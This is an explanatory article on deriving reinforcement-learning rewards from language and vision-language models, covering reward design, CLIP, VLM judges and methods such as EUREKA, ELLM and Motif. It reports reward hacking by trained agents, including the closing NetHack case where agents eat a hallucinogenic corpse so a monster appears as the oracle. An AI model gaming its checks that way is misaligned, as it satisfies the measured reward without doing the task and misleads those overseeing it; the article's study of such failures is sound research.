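# Language and vision–language models as a source of rewards for reinforcement learning

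## Rewards, and the ways a pretrained model can supply one

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot controller or a game-playing program, learns by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward in future. In a board game, the rules determine the reward, with 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. Most tasks people want a robot or software agent to do have no such rule, and engineers have traditionally written one by hand for each task.

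Since the early 2020s, researchers have also tried getting rewards from foundation models, which are large models pretrained on broad data such as text, captioned images and code, and then used for many tasks. These models can turn a goal written in ordinary language into a reward. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 114 methods that use foundation models to evaluate behaviour, for robots alone. These methods aim to replace the separate hand-built reward for each task with one shared evaluator that takes the task as an input.

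### A robot arm, a mug and a coffee machine

Suppose a robot arm is at a table with a mug and a coffee machine, and the instruction is "put the mug under the coffee machine". Meta-World, a benchmark of 50 simulated tasks for a single robot arm, includes a similar task called coffee-push. *Meta-World+* (2025), a revised edition of the benchmark, keeps it.

The state is the condition of the arm and its surroundings at one moment: the angles and speeds of the arm's joints, and the positions of the mug and the machine. An action is one short command to the arm. In *Hindsight Experience Replay*, Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated arm to push and lift objects using actions made up of four numbers. Three set where the gripper should move next, and the fourth sets the gap between its fingers. The policy is the rule, usually a neural network, by which the agent chooses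 its actions. After each action, the arm moves, the state changes, and the agent uses the policy to choose again. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in one attempt.

A reward function gives a number to a state, an action or a whole trajectory. When it gives a number r at every step, training tries to maximise the discounted return, which is the sum of those numbers with later ones counting for less:

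G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Suppose γ is 0.99 and the arm receives a single reward of 1 when the mug arrives. Arrival at step 50 gives a return of about 0.61, and arrival at step 100 gives about 0.37, so the training algorithm favours the quicker policy even though the reward itself doesn't depend on speed.

A reward of 1 when the mug is in place and 0 otherwise is sparse. It matches the instruction well, but an untrained arm moves more or less at random and will almost never push the mug into the right spot. When every attempt returns 0, the algorithm cannot distinguish a near miss from an attempt that came nowhere close. Andrychowicz and colleagues illustrate this with a toy problem in which the agent flips one bit of a string at a time and receives −1 at every step until the string matches a target. A 40-bit string has more than a trillion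 possible settings, and with longer strings a standard algorithm will in practice never receive any reward except −1.

A dense reward gives useful information at most steps. For the mug, it might be the negative of the distance between the mug and its destination, so that each centimetre closer raises the reward. A coarser version rewards the robot for reaching each stage of the task. *RoboColosseum* (2026), a benchmark that tests robots in real rooms, includes a task of placing a mug on a coaster, with a success rule and a partial-progress scale that were both written by hand. The task succeeds if the coaster fully supports the mug. The levels of the scale are no meaningful progress, lifting the mug, bringing it over the coaster, setting it down only partly supported, and full support with the gripper released. A number on such a scale is a progress score, an estimate of how much of the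 task the robot has completed.

Any reward an engineer picks may differ from the true reward, the score that correctly reflects what the person wanted, whether or not anyone can compute it. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues, 2026) writes the true reward as r and the synthetic one used in training as r̂ ("r-hat"). The policy learns only from r̂, so if r̂ is high for a mug beside the machine, the arm will learn to leave mugs there.

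### Writing the reward by hand, or paying people to give it

A program needs coordinates to check whether the mug is "under the machine". Simulators have them. DexSuite, a robot simulation package with its own coffee task, supplies the positions of the mug and the machine, and defines the goal as a mug in the machine's tray region. Exact information that a simulator has and a camera does not is called privileged state. On a real table, engineers use substitutes. Gumbsch and colleagues mention rewards that detect a successful placement by tracking coloured pixels in one part of the camera image, and call this method fragile. Even with perfect coordinates, the designer must choose the cut-offs. *RoboColosseum* counts a drawer as open only if it stays at 70 per cent or more of its full travel for at least a second. For the mug, the designer must decide how far off-centre is too far, whether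 a tilted mug counts and whether the gripper must have let go.

A designer who writes a dense reward also has to choose weights. Encouraging a policy to reach for the mug, grip it, carry it and set it down takes a term for each step, and the designer has to decide how much each term counts. Andrychowicz and colleagues cite an earlier project on stacking one brick on another that needed five fairly complicated terms, carefully weighted. People mostly find the weights by training a policy, looking at what it does and changing the numbers. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 24 expert practitioners, and 92 per cent had designed their latest reward function by trial and error. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) covers eight self-driving publications whose authors described their process, and in all eight cases they had tuned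 their rewards the same way. Benchmark designers also revise their rewards. Meta-World's *Reward Functions* page offers two versions, and for the original the designers adapted the reward for a single pick-and-place task to fit all the other tasks.

A reward can also allow shortcuts that the designer did not foresee. For example, a reward might give 0.5 for every step in which the gripper holds the mug, and 10 for delivering it, which ends the attempt. With γ at 0.99, holding the mug forever is worth 0.5 ÷ (1 − 0.99) = 50, while delivering it at once is worth 10, so the best policy under this reward never lets go of the mug. Booth and colleagues trace many faulty rewards to this kind of mistake. Experts tend to judge how good each state and action is compared with the others, while the algorithm maximises the discounted sum. Theorists have known since 1999 how to add guidance to a reward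 without changing which policy is best, but rewards tuned ad hoc usually lack that guarantee. Researchers call it reward hacking when a policy exploits such errors to raise its measured reward without doing the task.

A reward can also work throughout training and fail afterwards, because the designer had only certain situations in mind. The mug reward above, for example, doesn't account for a second mug already on the tray. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) concluded that an agent should treat a reward written for a particular context as evidence of what the designer wants, rather than as the definition of it.

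People can often recognise a well-placed mug even when they cannot write the rule for one, so an obvious alternative is to have them score the agent's behaviour. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, point out that reinforcement learning can need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, which makes direct human scoring prohibitively expensive. They instead had contractors pick the better of two clips, each one or two seconds long. They then trained a reward model, a network whose output serves as the reward, to predict a higher total reward for the clips people preferred. The reward model could score everything else the agent did.

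Each comparison took a contractor three to five seconds, and each task took between 30 minutes and five hours of human time. That is manageable for one task, but at the same rate, a robot meant to handle a thousand different instructions would need between 500 and 5,000 hours. The labellers also have to be available during training, because the clips come from the policy as it learns.

### Language models, CLIP and vision–language models

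A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of a text. Large ones have billions of parameters (adjustable numbers) and learn from terabytes of writing (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, *Survey on Large Language Model-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning*, 2024). Such a model can often do a task it never trained on, given only a description or a few examples in its input, which makes it useful for supplying rewards. Using a model without any training or examples for the task is called zero-shot. The model takes in and produces text, including computer code, so it has no information about the table, the mug or the camera image unless something else describes them in words.

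CLIP is a family of models that connect images with text but don't generate either. Each model has one part for images and one for text, and each part turns its input into a vector, a long list of numbers. Training on captioned images brings the vectors of matching pairs close together, so the vector for a photograph of a mug on a tray should be close to the vector for the words "a mug on a tray". The usual measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, a single number that is quick to compute.

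A generative vision–language model, or VLM, takes images or video and text as input and outputs text. Most consist of an image encoder feeding a language model. An engineer can show one a video of the arm and ask whether the mug is under the machine, how much of the job remains or what went wrong. This is more flexible than comparing two CLIP vectors, but each judgement takes more computing time.

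### From a written goal to a number

A language model alone can supply a reward in two ways. In one, a program describes the state in words ("the mug is on the tray, upright; the gripper is open") and the model judges whether the description meets the goal. This suits text games and negotiations, where the state is already in words. In the other, the model receives the instruction and a list of the variables that the simulator exposes, and writes a reward function as code. The code, rather than the model, then scores the state at every step of training, so the model is needed again only to revise the function.

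Models that handle images can supply rewards based on camera frames. With CLIP, the reward is the similarity between the current frame and a sentence describing the finished task. With a VLM, the reward depends on the question the engineer asks. The VLM can act as a success detector, answering whether the task is complete with a yes or no, or a probability of "yes". It can also estimate the percentage completed, or pick the better of two attempts. These picks are used to train a reward model, as the contractors' picks were in Christiano and colleagues' work.

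| Route | What goes in | What comes out | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model judges a description | Goal and a text account of the state or trajectory | Yes or no, a score, or a preference | Something that puts the state into words |
| Language model writes code | Goal and a list of available variables | A program that computes the reward | Those variables at every step, usually privileged state |
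| CLIP-style similarity | Goal as a caption, and an image | A similarity score | Camera |
| VLM, success | Goal, and an image or video | Yes or no, or a probability | Camera, with the deciding moment in view |
| VLM, progress | Goal, and usually the video so far | A progress score | Camera and recent history |
| VLM, preference | Goal, and two images or clips | A choice, later turned into a reward model | Camera and stored attempts to compare |

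The choice often depends on the last column. Code that reads exact positions can be precise and easy to inspect, but Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* that the variables it needs are often noisy or missing outside simulators and specially instrumented rooms. Cameras are available almost anywhere, though a single image can leave out necessary information. A mug hovering above the tray looks the same whether the arm is about to set it down or has just picked it up again. Video resolves some of these cases, but a judgement that needs the whole video arrives only after the attempt has ended, too late to guide individual steps.

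Outputs that look alike can also mean different things. A value of 0.7 might be a probability that the task is done, an estimate that 70 per cent of it is done, or a similarity with no natural scale. Zhang and colleagues caution that raw scores from a frozen model (one used without further training) often need rescaling or a threshold before they can serve as rewards.

### Interpreting the goal and recognising the state

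However a pretrained model supplies a reward, someone or something must interpret the instruction and then recognise whether the current state satisfies it. Andrychowicz and colleagues represent a goal g as a test f_g(s) that returns 1 if state s satisfies the goal and 0 if it does not. In this notation, interpreting the instruction means choosing the right test, and recognising the state means applying that test correctly. Liang and colleagues likewise treat an evaluator as a function of two inputs, a task specification and the evidence from the execution.

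A model can fail at interpreting the instruction or at judging the image, independently of the other. "Under the coffee machine" should mean on the tray beneath the spout. A model that took it to mean on the table below the machine's body would score states against the wrong goal, even if it located every object correctly. A model with the right interpretation could still mistake a mug in front of the tray for one on it if the camera faces the machine head-on.

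The text given to the model can leave out part of the goal. *MVR* (2026), a method for shaping rewards with video, phrases its robot tasks as captions rather than commands. The caption for pushing an object to a target location is "a robot gripper pushing a cylinder", which leaves out the target location. For a simulated humanoid, walking on flat ground, climbing stairs and crossing a slope all have the same caption, "a humanoid robot walking". Even an evaluator that matched behavior to these captions perfectly would have no basis for preferring the right destination.

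*Being-0* (2025), a humanoid robot system that uses a VLM to check its own progress, gives an example in which the two jobs are visibly separate. The robot was instructed to take a cup from the table and get coffee from the machine. The VLM's output described the cup as correctly placed on the drip tray but the overall task as not yet successful, because the robot "still needs to get coffee from the machine". The same picture would have counted as a success if the instruction had been "put the mug under the coffee machine".

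The routes divide the work of interpreting the goal and recognising what is in the scene differently, which affects where an engineer should look when a reward goes wrong. When a language model writes code, it interprets the goal and the simulator supplies the facts. The likely faults are in the test itself, such as a wrong guess about whether the variable for the machine's position refers to its base or its tray. When a language model judges a description, whatever wrote the description has already done much of the recognising, and the model cannot recover details that were left out. CLIP combines both jobs in one similarity score, so an engineer cannot tell from a low score for a well-placed mug which job failed. A VLM also does both, but an engineer can ask it to write down its interpretation of the goal and what it finds in the image before it gives a verdict, and can then check each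 against the video.

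## Why pretraining on text, captions and code teaches a model about goals

Scoring an attempt at "put the mug under the coffee machine" requires filling in details that the instruction omits. A pretrained model can fill them in only to the extent that its training data covered them.

### Text and code

Recipes, manuals and repair forums name a goal, list the steps in their usual order and often describe the finished result. A language model predicts such text better once it has learned the order of the steps and how people describe a finished job. *From Laws to Motivation* (2024), a method for guiding game-playing agents, gives the example of the game Minecraft, where a wooden pickaxe takes three planks and two sticks. A language model's knowledge of this recipe is enough to reward an agent for gathering each of them. A similar game may use a different recipe, in which case knowledge of Minecraft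 no longer helps.

Models seem to learn general procedures as well as single facts. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) traced which training documents most influenced a model's answers. In mathematical reasoning, documents that influenced the answer to one question tended to influence answers to others that needed the same procedure with different numbers. Code was strongly over-represented among the influential documents. The study did not cover household tasks, but if the same holds for them, a model could work out what counts as completing an instruction that appears nowhere in its training data.

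Public code includes robot simulators, geometry libraries and reward functions written for earlier tasks. A model trained on it can learn that a simulator stores a position as three coordinates, that the distance between two objects is the length of the difference between their positions, and that programmers often pass a distance through an exponential to keep a reward between 0 and 1.

In *EUREKA*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023) gave the language model GPT-4 a task description and a simulator's source code with the reward removed. In one example, a robot hand had to turn an object to a target orientation. GPT-4 picked sensible variables from the code, including the object's rotation, the target rotation and the fingertip positions. But its first version added the distance between the object and the nearest fingertip to the reward, so the reward rose as the hand moved away from the object.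 A revised version used an exponential that grows as the fingertip gets closer. Ma and colleagues suspect that human designers have a similar weakness, because choosing the relevant variables is mostly common sense, while combining them into a good reward takes experience with reinforcement learning.

### Captioned images and the contrastive objective

Captioned images connect the word "mug" with what a camera records, which text alone doesn't do. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), the paper that introduced CLIP, used 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet. In its experiments, training the model to match captions to images was four times as efficient as training it to predict a caption.

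The matching task is called contrastive because the model learns from right and wrong pairs together. *DiffCLIP* (2025) writes it out in full. Training takes a batch of N images with their N captions. The image encoder gives image i the vector uᵢ and the text encoder gives caption j the vector vⱼ, both scaled to length 1. The similarity of image i and caption j is then

Sᵢⱼ = (uᵢ · vⱼ) / τ

where uᵢ · vⱼ is the cosine of the angle between the vectors, and τ, the temperature, is a positive number that controls how much small differences count. Training minimises the loss

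L = −(1/2N) Σᵢ [ log( exp(Sᵢᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(Sᵢⱼ) ) + log( exp(Sᵢᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(Sⱼᵢ) ) ]

The first fraction is the probability the model gives to the right caption for image i, out of all the captions in the batch. The second is the probability it gives to the right image for caption i.

In a batch of three captions, for example, a photograph of a mug on a tray might have a cosine similarity of 0.30 with its own caption, 0.25 with "a cup on a shelf" and 0.05 with "a dog on a beach". Dividing these by a τ of 0.05 gives 6, 5 and 1, and the right caption gets a probability of about 73 per cent. Training adjusts both encoders to raise that probability, which also pushes mismatched vectors apart. Images that would suit similar captions should therefore end up with similar vectors, as *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) explains, so a mug in a robot's camera frame can have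 a vector close to those of mugs in holiday photographs.

*Understanding Transferable Representation Learning and Zero-shot Transfer in CLIP* (2023) describes CLIP as learning a score function f(x, y) of an image x and a text y. The function accepts any sentence, so it can score camera frames against a goal that nobody has written a reward for.

Training with this formula doesn't guarantee that any particular similarity value means "finished", because adding the same amount to every similarity leaves both fractions unchanged. The similarity also need not rise steadily as the arm approaches the goal, because the loss doesn't include time. And the model only has to rank the right caption above the others in the batch. If the others are about dogs and beaches, it can find the right one from the word "mug" and ignore "under". Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) mention in *Scale Can't Overcome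 Pragmatics* that some researchers blame such easy comparisons for these models' poor reasoning and add harder mismatches to each batch.

### How predicting the next word can answer "is this task done?"

A generative VLM processes video frames and a text prompt, then assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Its training text contains many questions followed by answers, and many statements marked true or false. So when a prompt ends with a question about a video, the probability of "True" as the next token depends on what the video shows.

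Chen, Harrison and colleagues (2026), in *TOPReward*, use that probability directly. Their prompt contains the video, a statement that it shows a robot completing the task, and a request to decide whether the statement is true. The score after t frames is

rₜ = log p("True" | frames 1 to t, prompt)

If the probability of "True" is 2 per cent when the arm starts moving and 60 per cent once the mug is on the tray, the score rises from about −3.9 to −0.5. The model needs no training on robots or rewards.

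Reading a model's token probabilities can work much better than asking it to write a number. Chen and colleagues compared their method with GVL, which prompts a VLM to write a completion percentage for each frame, on 497 successful robot episodes. Both methods used the same open model, Qwen3-VL-8B. On a measure of how well the scores followed the true order of the frames, where 1 is perfect agreement, token probabilities reached 0.94 and written percentages 0.32. They conclude that open models understand the videos better than their written numbers suggest. However, GVL also shuffles the frames before the model scores them, so the methods differ in more than how they obtain the score. With Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, on a different collection of robot data, GVL did better, at 0.57 against 0.43. Chen and colleagues think this is partly because Google's interface forces the prompt into a chat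 format.

### What the data leave out

People write captions for other people, and they skip whatever seems obvious or unimportant. Kamath and colleagues call this reporting bias. Someone sharing a photograph of a cat and a dog will write "a cat and a dog", because "a cat left of a dog" would suggest that the position mattered.

To measure the effect, they searched LAION-2B, a public collection of web images and captions, for words that express spatial relations, counts, negation and order in time. They then checked samples by hand, because a search for "right of" also finds "right of way". By their estimate, only 0.1 per cent of captions described a spatial relation visible in the image, while 3.2 per cent contained the word "black".

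The gap matters when an instruction contains a word like "under". Kamath and colleagues tested models on 412 photographs of pairs of household objects, asking whether one object was on, under, left of or right of the other. Five CLIP-type models trained on LAION scored between 26 and 31 per cent, when guessing would score 25, and the bigger ones did no better than the smallest. Generative models from 2024 or earlier ranged from 38 per cent for LLaVA-1.5-7B to over 98 per cent for Gemini 1.5 Flash. So VLMs can learn simple spatial relations, at least between two objects shown on their own. Google doesn't publish Gemini's training data, so outsiders can't tell what made the difference.

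Explicitly asking annotators for information that captions usually omit can fill some of the gaps. When Kamath and colleagues gave annotators the instructions from COCO, a standard captioning dataset, 2 captions in 100 described what came before or after the moment in the picture. When they explicitly asked for this information, 44 in 100 did. Asking for longer captions mostly added more of what people already tended to mention.

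Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) argue in *Position* that robot datasets contain too little bad behaviour. Failures take up robot time and can break hardware. Because most robot policies learn by imitating experts, researchers also filter failed attempts out of the data or never release them. A reward model trained on what remains gets many examples of hands approaching objects, and nearly all of them end in success.

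Tian and colleagues compared three reward models with human judges on real robot videos. On picking and placing objects, the models agreed with the human choice between two attempts 72 to 77 per cent of the time. On tool use, they agreed 52 to 62 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. In a separate video, a robot lifted a lid and knocked it into a bowl it had been told to avoid, but all three models still gave high rewards. A lack of failures in robot training data can't fully explain these errors, because one of the models was GPT-5, used with a prompt and no robot-specific training. Tian and colleagues believe that such failures are also rare in general pretraining data. Showing GPT-5 real failure videos as examples brought its scores closer to the human ones.

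Failures are relatively scarce even in datasets built to include them. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *ROBOMETER*, assembled about 1.06 million trajectories and deliberately included failed ones. By their own categories, 80 per cent come from expert demonstration datasets and only 13 per cent from datasets that mix successes and failures. Nearly three quarters of that 13 per cent was recorded in simulators.

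### Replacing the pretrained backbone

Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues also tested whether pretraining matters for a reward model. They built their reward model, Robometer, by training the VLM Qwen3-VL-4B further on their trajectories. The VLM is Robometer's backbone, the large network that does most of the processing. For comparison, they replaced the VLM with a 500-million-parameter transformer, based on the design of an earlier reward model, ReWiND, and trained it on the same trajectories.

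Both versions then scored attempts at the same tasks, some failed, some partly successful and some successful, in scenes from three institutions that none of the compared models had trained on. Agreement with the correct ranking, measured by Kendall's tau, fell from 0.64 to 0.01. Tau is 1 when two rankings match and −1 when one reverses the other. If there are no ties, 0.64 means putting about 82 of every 100 pairs in the right order, and 0.01 is about as good as guessing at random.

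The large drop may not be due only to the loss of pretraining, because the replacement also had a different architecture and about an eighth of the parameters. It still benefited from some pretraining, as it received image features from DINOv2 and sentence features from MiniLM, two smaller pretrained models. But it had no large network that had already learned from images and language together. A cleaner test would train the same four-billion-parameter network from random weights.

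Pretraining alone wasn't enough either. On the same unseen scenes, TOPReward, which uses a pretrained Qwen model without any reward training, reached a tau of 0.13. Following the progress of a successful attempt is evidently easier than telling a good attempt from a bad one. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues also fine-tuned plain Qwen3-VL-4B on RoboFAC, a moderately sized set of 11,000 trajectories with robot failures and corrections. The fine-tuned model reached at most 0.10 on that dataset, while Robometer reached 0.44 without training on any of it. In these experiments, good rankings required both a pretrained VLM and a large amount of training on rewards.

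### Could the models have memorised the benchmarks?

Many benchmark environments are public, often with their reward functions. A language model that writes a good reward for one of them may be repeating what it saw in training. If so, the result is weak evidence that the model can write a good reward for a new task.

Models sometimes repeat remembered answers. *When Names Disappear* (2025) changed the inputs to known programming problems and counted how often models gave the old output instead of the new one. This happened occasionally, and disguising the names in the code mostly stopped it, which suggests that familiar names help trigger the memory. A similar test on a simulator would be harder to interpret. A name like "fingertip_pos" might trigger a memory, but it also describes what the variable contains, so a worse reward after renaming wouldn't prove that the model had memorised the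 original.

Part of Ma and colleagues' answer to the objection is that the two benchmark suites they used came out around or after GPT-4's training cut-off of September 2021. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because one of the suites includes cart-pole balancing, a decades-old textbook problem, and newer models have later cut-offs. Their comparison with the benchmarks' own rewards is more convincing. Most of the generated rewards correlated only weakly with the human-written ones and still trained better policies, and the correlation was lowest on the hardest tasks. A model reproducing the published rewards would show the opposite pattern. They also created a new task, spinning a pen in a simulated robot hand, and trained a policy for it with a generated reward, although they built the task on an existing environment for the same hand.

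Models can write poor rewards even for well-known tasks, which suggests that memory is not the main source of their ability. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Haiku 4.5 on MiniGrid, a popular public set of small grid puzzles. On one puzzle that involves getting past lava, agents succeeded 64 per cent of the time with only the puzzle's own reward, and 38 per cent with a reward the model had written in one attempt. Common faults included giving bonuses repeatedly and misunderstanding the variables the program supplied. *LLM-Explorer* (2025), which uses a language model to guide exploration rather than to write rewards, found that giving the model only a task's name worked worse than describing the task without naming it, although the name should help more if the model were relying on recall.

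The most demanding test uses environments that differ from anything published. In *WATERFALL*, Triantafyllidis, Christianos and colleagues (2026) altered public environments and randomised their layouts. In their version of Meta-World's button-pressing task, the visible button opens a cover that hides a second button, and the robot has to press both. They gave the model the variables available to the policy, but no description of the task. Rewards written in a single attempt produced no successes. Policies solved the tasks when trained on rewards that the model had revised over several rounds, after a VLM compared videos of the resulting behaviour. The failure of the first attempts is only weak evidence about whether the model relies on memory of published tasks, because it had no way to identify the goal.

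The VLM's judgements are more informative. In one environment, a game, the agent has to find a key, unlock a chamber, pick up an artefact and use it to defeat a guardian, while avoiding a decoy chest. Triantafyllidis and colleagues compared the VLM's choices with measured success and found that it had picked the better of two policies in 169 of 180 comparisons. They ran this check at a single stage of training, with two policies that clearly stood out from the rest, so the VLM might choose less accurately between more similar policies. No published reward existed for this game, so the VLM could not have memorised one. It could only draw on patterns common in text and pictures about games, such as keys opening doors and guardians standing in front of whatever the player is supposed to reach.

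## Language models that judge states described in text

The simplest way to get a reward from a language model is to describe in words what the agent did, state the goal, and ask the model for a verdict. The description comes from a captioner, which turns a state or trajectory s into a text c(s). A captioner can be a template filled in from simulator data, a trained network, or just the messages a game already prints. The language model receives the caption and the goal g, and a short program converts its answer into a number:

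r̂(s, g) = J(g, c(s))

Here J stands for the model together with its prompt and the program that parses its answer. The formula depends on the state only through its caption. Three designs from 2023 established the approach. Their captions range from full transcripts to single lines of text.

### A yes or no on bargaining behaviour

In *Reward Design with Language Models*, Kwon, Xie and colleagues (2023) used GPT-3 to train agents for bargaining and other simple games. They gave it a prompt containing an explanation of the task, the user's objective and an account of the episode, and asked whether the agent's behaviour fit the objective. The agent received a reward of 1 for a yes and 0 for a no.

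In the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, both get nothing. The agent had to respond as a particular user would, for example by rejecting any offer below 30 per cent. GPT-3's prompt contained either ten labelled examples or one example with a short explanation, but never the rule itself. With ten examples, GPT-3 and a conventional classifier trained on the same examples did about equally well. With one example, only GPT-3 remained accurate. Without the explanation, its accuracy fell by about 32 per cent on average.

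The second task used four classic two-player games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma. The prompt listed a game's four possible outcomes, and GPT-3 had to pick those that satisfied a named objective, such as equality or Pareto-optimality (no player can gain without another losing). The prompt included no examples, so the baseline was GPT-3 with no objective in the prompt.

In the third task, an agent called Alice negotiated with a partner, Bob, over books, hats and balls. Each objective was a negotiating style, such as "stubborn" (Alice keeps repeating the same proposal) or "competitive" (Alice ends up with more points than Bob). The prompt contained three example negotiations with explanations, but no definition of the style.

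| Task | Correct rewards: GPT-3 | Correct rewards: comparison | Agent accuracy: GPT-3 reward | Agent accuracy: comparison reward | Agent accuracy: true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ultimatum Game | 91% | 67% | 90% | 67% | 100% |
| Two-player games | 61% | 19% | 88% | 54% | 100% |
| Negotiation | 90% | 50% | 80% | 33% | 84% |

The negotiating agents did almost as well as agents trained on the true reward. A transcript contains every proposal Alice made, which is all a judge needs to recognise stubbornness. But a complete description isn't always enough. In the two-player games, the prompt contained every outcome and payoff, yet GPT-3 gave fully correct answers only 61 per cent of the time. It could define most of the objectives but often failed to apply them. Accuracy usually fell further when Kwon and colleagues shuffled which payoffs went with which actions. They suspect that GPT-3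 had seen the standard versions in training. The agents did better than GPT-3's labels because an agent only has to find one acceptable outcome.

Kwon and colleagues also ran a small study in which ten users each picked a negotiating style, or made up their own, and labelled three examples. On average, the users rated the resulting agents 3.7 out of 5 for matching the style, and agents trained on reversed labels 1.6. This shows that the labels steered the agents in the right direction, though agents trained to do the opposite are a weak baseline.

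### Rewarding goals that make sense in context

An agent can also use a language model to decide what is worth trying when nobody has set a task. Du, Watkins and colleagues (2023) present one such method, ELLM, in *Guiding Pretraining in Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Models*. They tested it in Crafter, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft, after expanding the agent's set of actions to 260, many of them nonsensical, such as drinking a furnace.

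At each step, a captioner lists what the agent can see, what it is carrying and whether it is, say, hungry. The language model Codex then suggests goals. If a tree, a plant and a skeleton are in view, it might suggest chopping the tree, eating the plant or attacking the skeleton. After the agent acts, another captioner describes what happened, and a smaller language model, SentenceBERT, turns this caption and each goal gᵢ into vectors. The reward depends on the best match:

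Δ = maxᵢ cos(E(caption), E(gᵢ)), and r̂ = Δ if Δ > T, otherwise 0

E is the SentenceBERT encoder and T is a threshold. The agent can earn each goal's reward only once per episode. Without that limit, it learned to repeat a few easy goals.

ELLM agents unlocked about six of the game's achievements per episode. Agents rewarded for novelty alone unlocked fewer than three, and agents given exact rewards for sensible goals unlocked about nine. About 65 per cent of Codex's suggestions were sensible and achievable, and 32 per cent of the goals that agents earned rewards for made little sense. Codex also never suggested making a wooden pickaxe, which the agent needs for mining stone.

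Du and colleagues also tested a household simulator, Housekeep, in which a robot tidies misplaced objects. They asked a version of GPT-3 whether each object belonged in each possible place. It rejected 88 to 94 per cent of the wrong places, but accepted only 50 to 88 per cent of the right ones, depending on the room. Robots tidied much more successfully in the two rooms where the model accepted the right places most often. Some of the "errors" were reasonable choices, such as putting a vase on the living-room table. The correct answers came from a survey of where people keep things, and the model could not have worked out the survey's results from a description of the room.

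### Motif and the preference loss

Asking a large model about every step is too slow for games that take billions of steps to learn. In *Motif*, Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) instead had a language model compare examples from a fixed set, then trained a small reward model on its choices. Christiano and colleagues had done much the same with choices made by human contractors.

The experiments used NetHack, a difficult game in which the player explores a randomly generated dungeon. The game prints a short message on 10 to 20 per cent of screens, and these messages served as captions. The language model, Llama 2 70B, was given two messages at a time and prompted to recall the aim of NetHack, analyse both messages and choose the one that suggested more progress, or neither. The dataset contained about 500,000 pairs.

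The reward model gives each observation o a score r(o). The probability it assigns to the first observation being better is

P(o₁ ≻ o₂) = exp(r(o₁)) / [exp(r(o₁)) + exp(r(o₂))]

If y is Llama's answer, the loss for one pair is

- −log P(o₁ ≻ o₂) when y = 1
- −log P(o₂ ≻ o₁) when y = 2
- −½ [log P(o₁ ≻ o₂) + log P(o₂ ≻ o₁)] when y is "neither"

Training minimises the average loss over all pairs.

In one pair, Llama chose the first message, "There is a staircase up here. You see here an orcish helm.", over the second, "It's solid stone.", which appears when the player walks into a wall. Suppose the reward model initially scores both messages at 0. Then P is 0.5 and the loss is −log 0.5, or about 0.69. If training moves the scores to 1 and −1, P rises to about 0.88 and the loss falls to 0.13. For a pair marked "neither", such as an empty message and "It's solid stone.", the same gap would raise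 the loss from 0.69 to 1.13, so training moves those scores closer together.

Llama's explanation for its choice wrongly treats the staircase as a chance to go deeper into the dungeon. In NetHack, this message means a staircase leading up. The choice is still defensible, because a helmet is useful and a wall isn't. The reward model is trained only on the choice, so later training wouldn't reveal the faulty reasoning.

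Before using the scores as rewards, Klissarov and colleagues set those below the median to zero. They divided each remaining score by the cube of the number of times its message had appeared in the episode, so a second appearance earns an eighth of the original reward. Without this reduction, agents got stuck trying to use objects that they couldn't use with the available actions.

An agent trained only on these rewards achieved a higher game score than one trained on the score itself. It also behaved more like a human player. Killing the pet that accompanies the player raises the score, and agents trained on the score did so in 99 per cent of games. Agents trained on Motif's reward did so in 33 per cent, though this figure varied a lot between runs.

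### Learning the reward during training

Motif's examples came from agents at different stages of a billion-step training run on the game score. That is a problem for tasks without a usable score, which most need a new reward. *Online Intrinsic Rewards for Decision Making Agents from Large Language Model Feedback* (Zheng, Henaff and colleagues, 2024) removed the need for examples from such a run with a system called ONI. While the agent plays, a separate server running Llama 3.1 8B labels some of the messages it receives as helpful or unhelpful. ONI updates the reward continually, without pausing the game for the language model.

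Zheng and colleagues tried three ways of using the model's feedback. The first stores the labels in a table and gives no reward for messages not yet in it. The second trains a classifier on the labels, which can also score new messages. The third uses the model's comparisons between pairs of messages, as Motif does. In a run of two billion steps, the model labelled about 810,000 messages, or 0.04 per cent of the steps. Even so, the classifier version matched Motif on three of four tasks, without the billion steps of earlier play that Motif used. The table version did nearly as well, probably because messages repeat often early in the game. When only 1 per cent of the labels were kept, the table version got much worse and the classifier version did not.

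They also tested a low-compute alternative, similar to ELLM, that rewarded messages for containing words like those in the goal. It did well on the standard tasks. But agents trained to "collect gold but do not kill monsters" behaved almost exactly like agents trained to do the reverse, because the two goals use nearly the same words. Agents trained on the language model's labels behaved differently under the two goals. This result doesn't necessarily apply to ELLM itself, since the alternative averaged the vectors of individual words, while ELLM uses SentenceBERT, which encodes whole sentences.

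### Finding the oracle without leaving the first level

One NetHack task is to find the oracle, a character who lives more than five levels down. The environment gives a reward of 50 for success and nothing otherwise. Agents trained on this reward alone never succeeded. When Klissarov and colleagues added Motif's reward, the success rate rose to about 30 per cent, but the agents almost never went below the first level.

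The agents had found another way to trigger the reward. An agent would survive for thousands of turns until it met a monster called a yellow mold, then kill it and eat its hallucinogenic corpse. While a player hallucinates, NetHack displays monsters as other characters, so the agent stood next to a monster without attacking it until the monster happened to look like the oracle. The environment then marked the task complete, because it checked only what the neighbouring character looked like.

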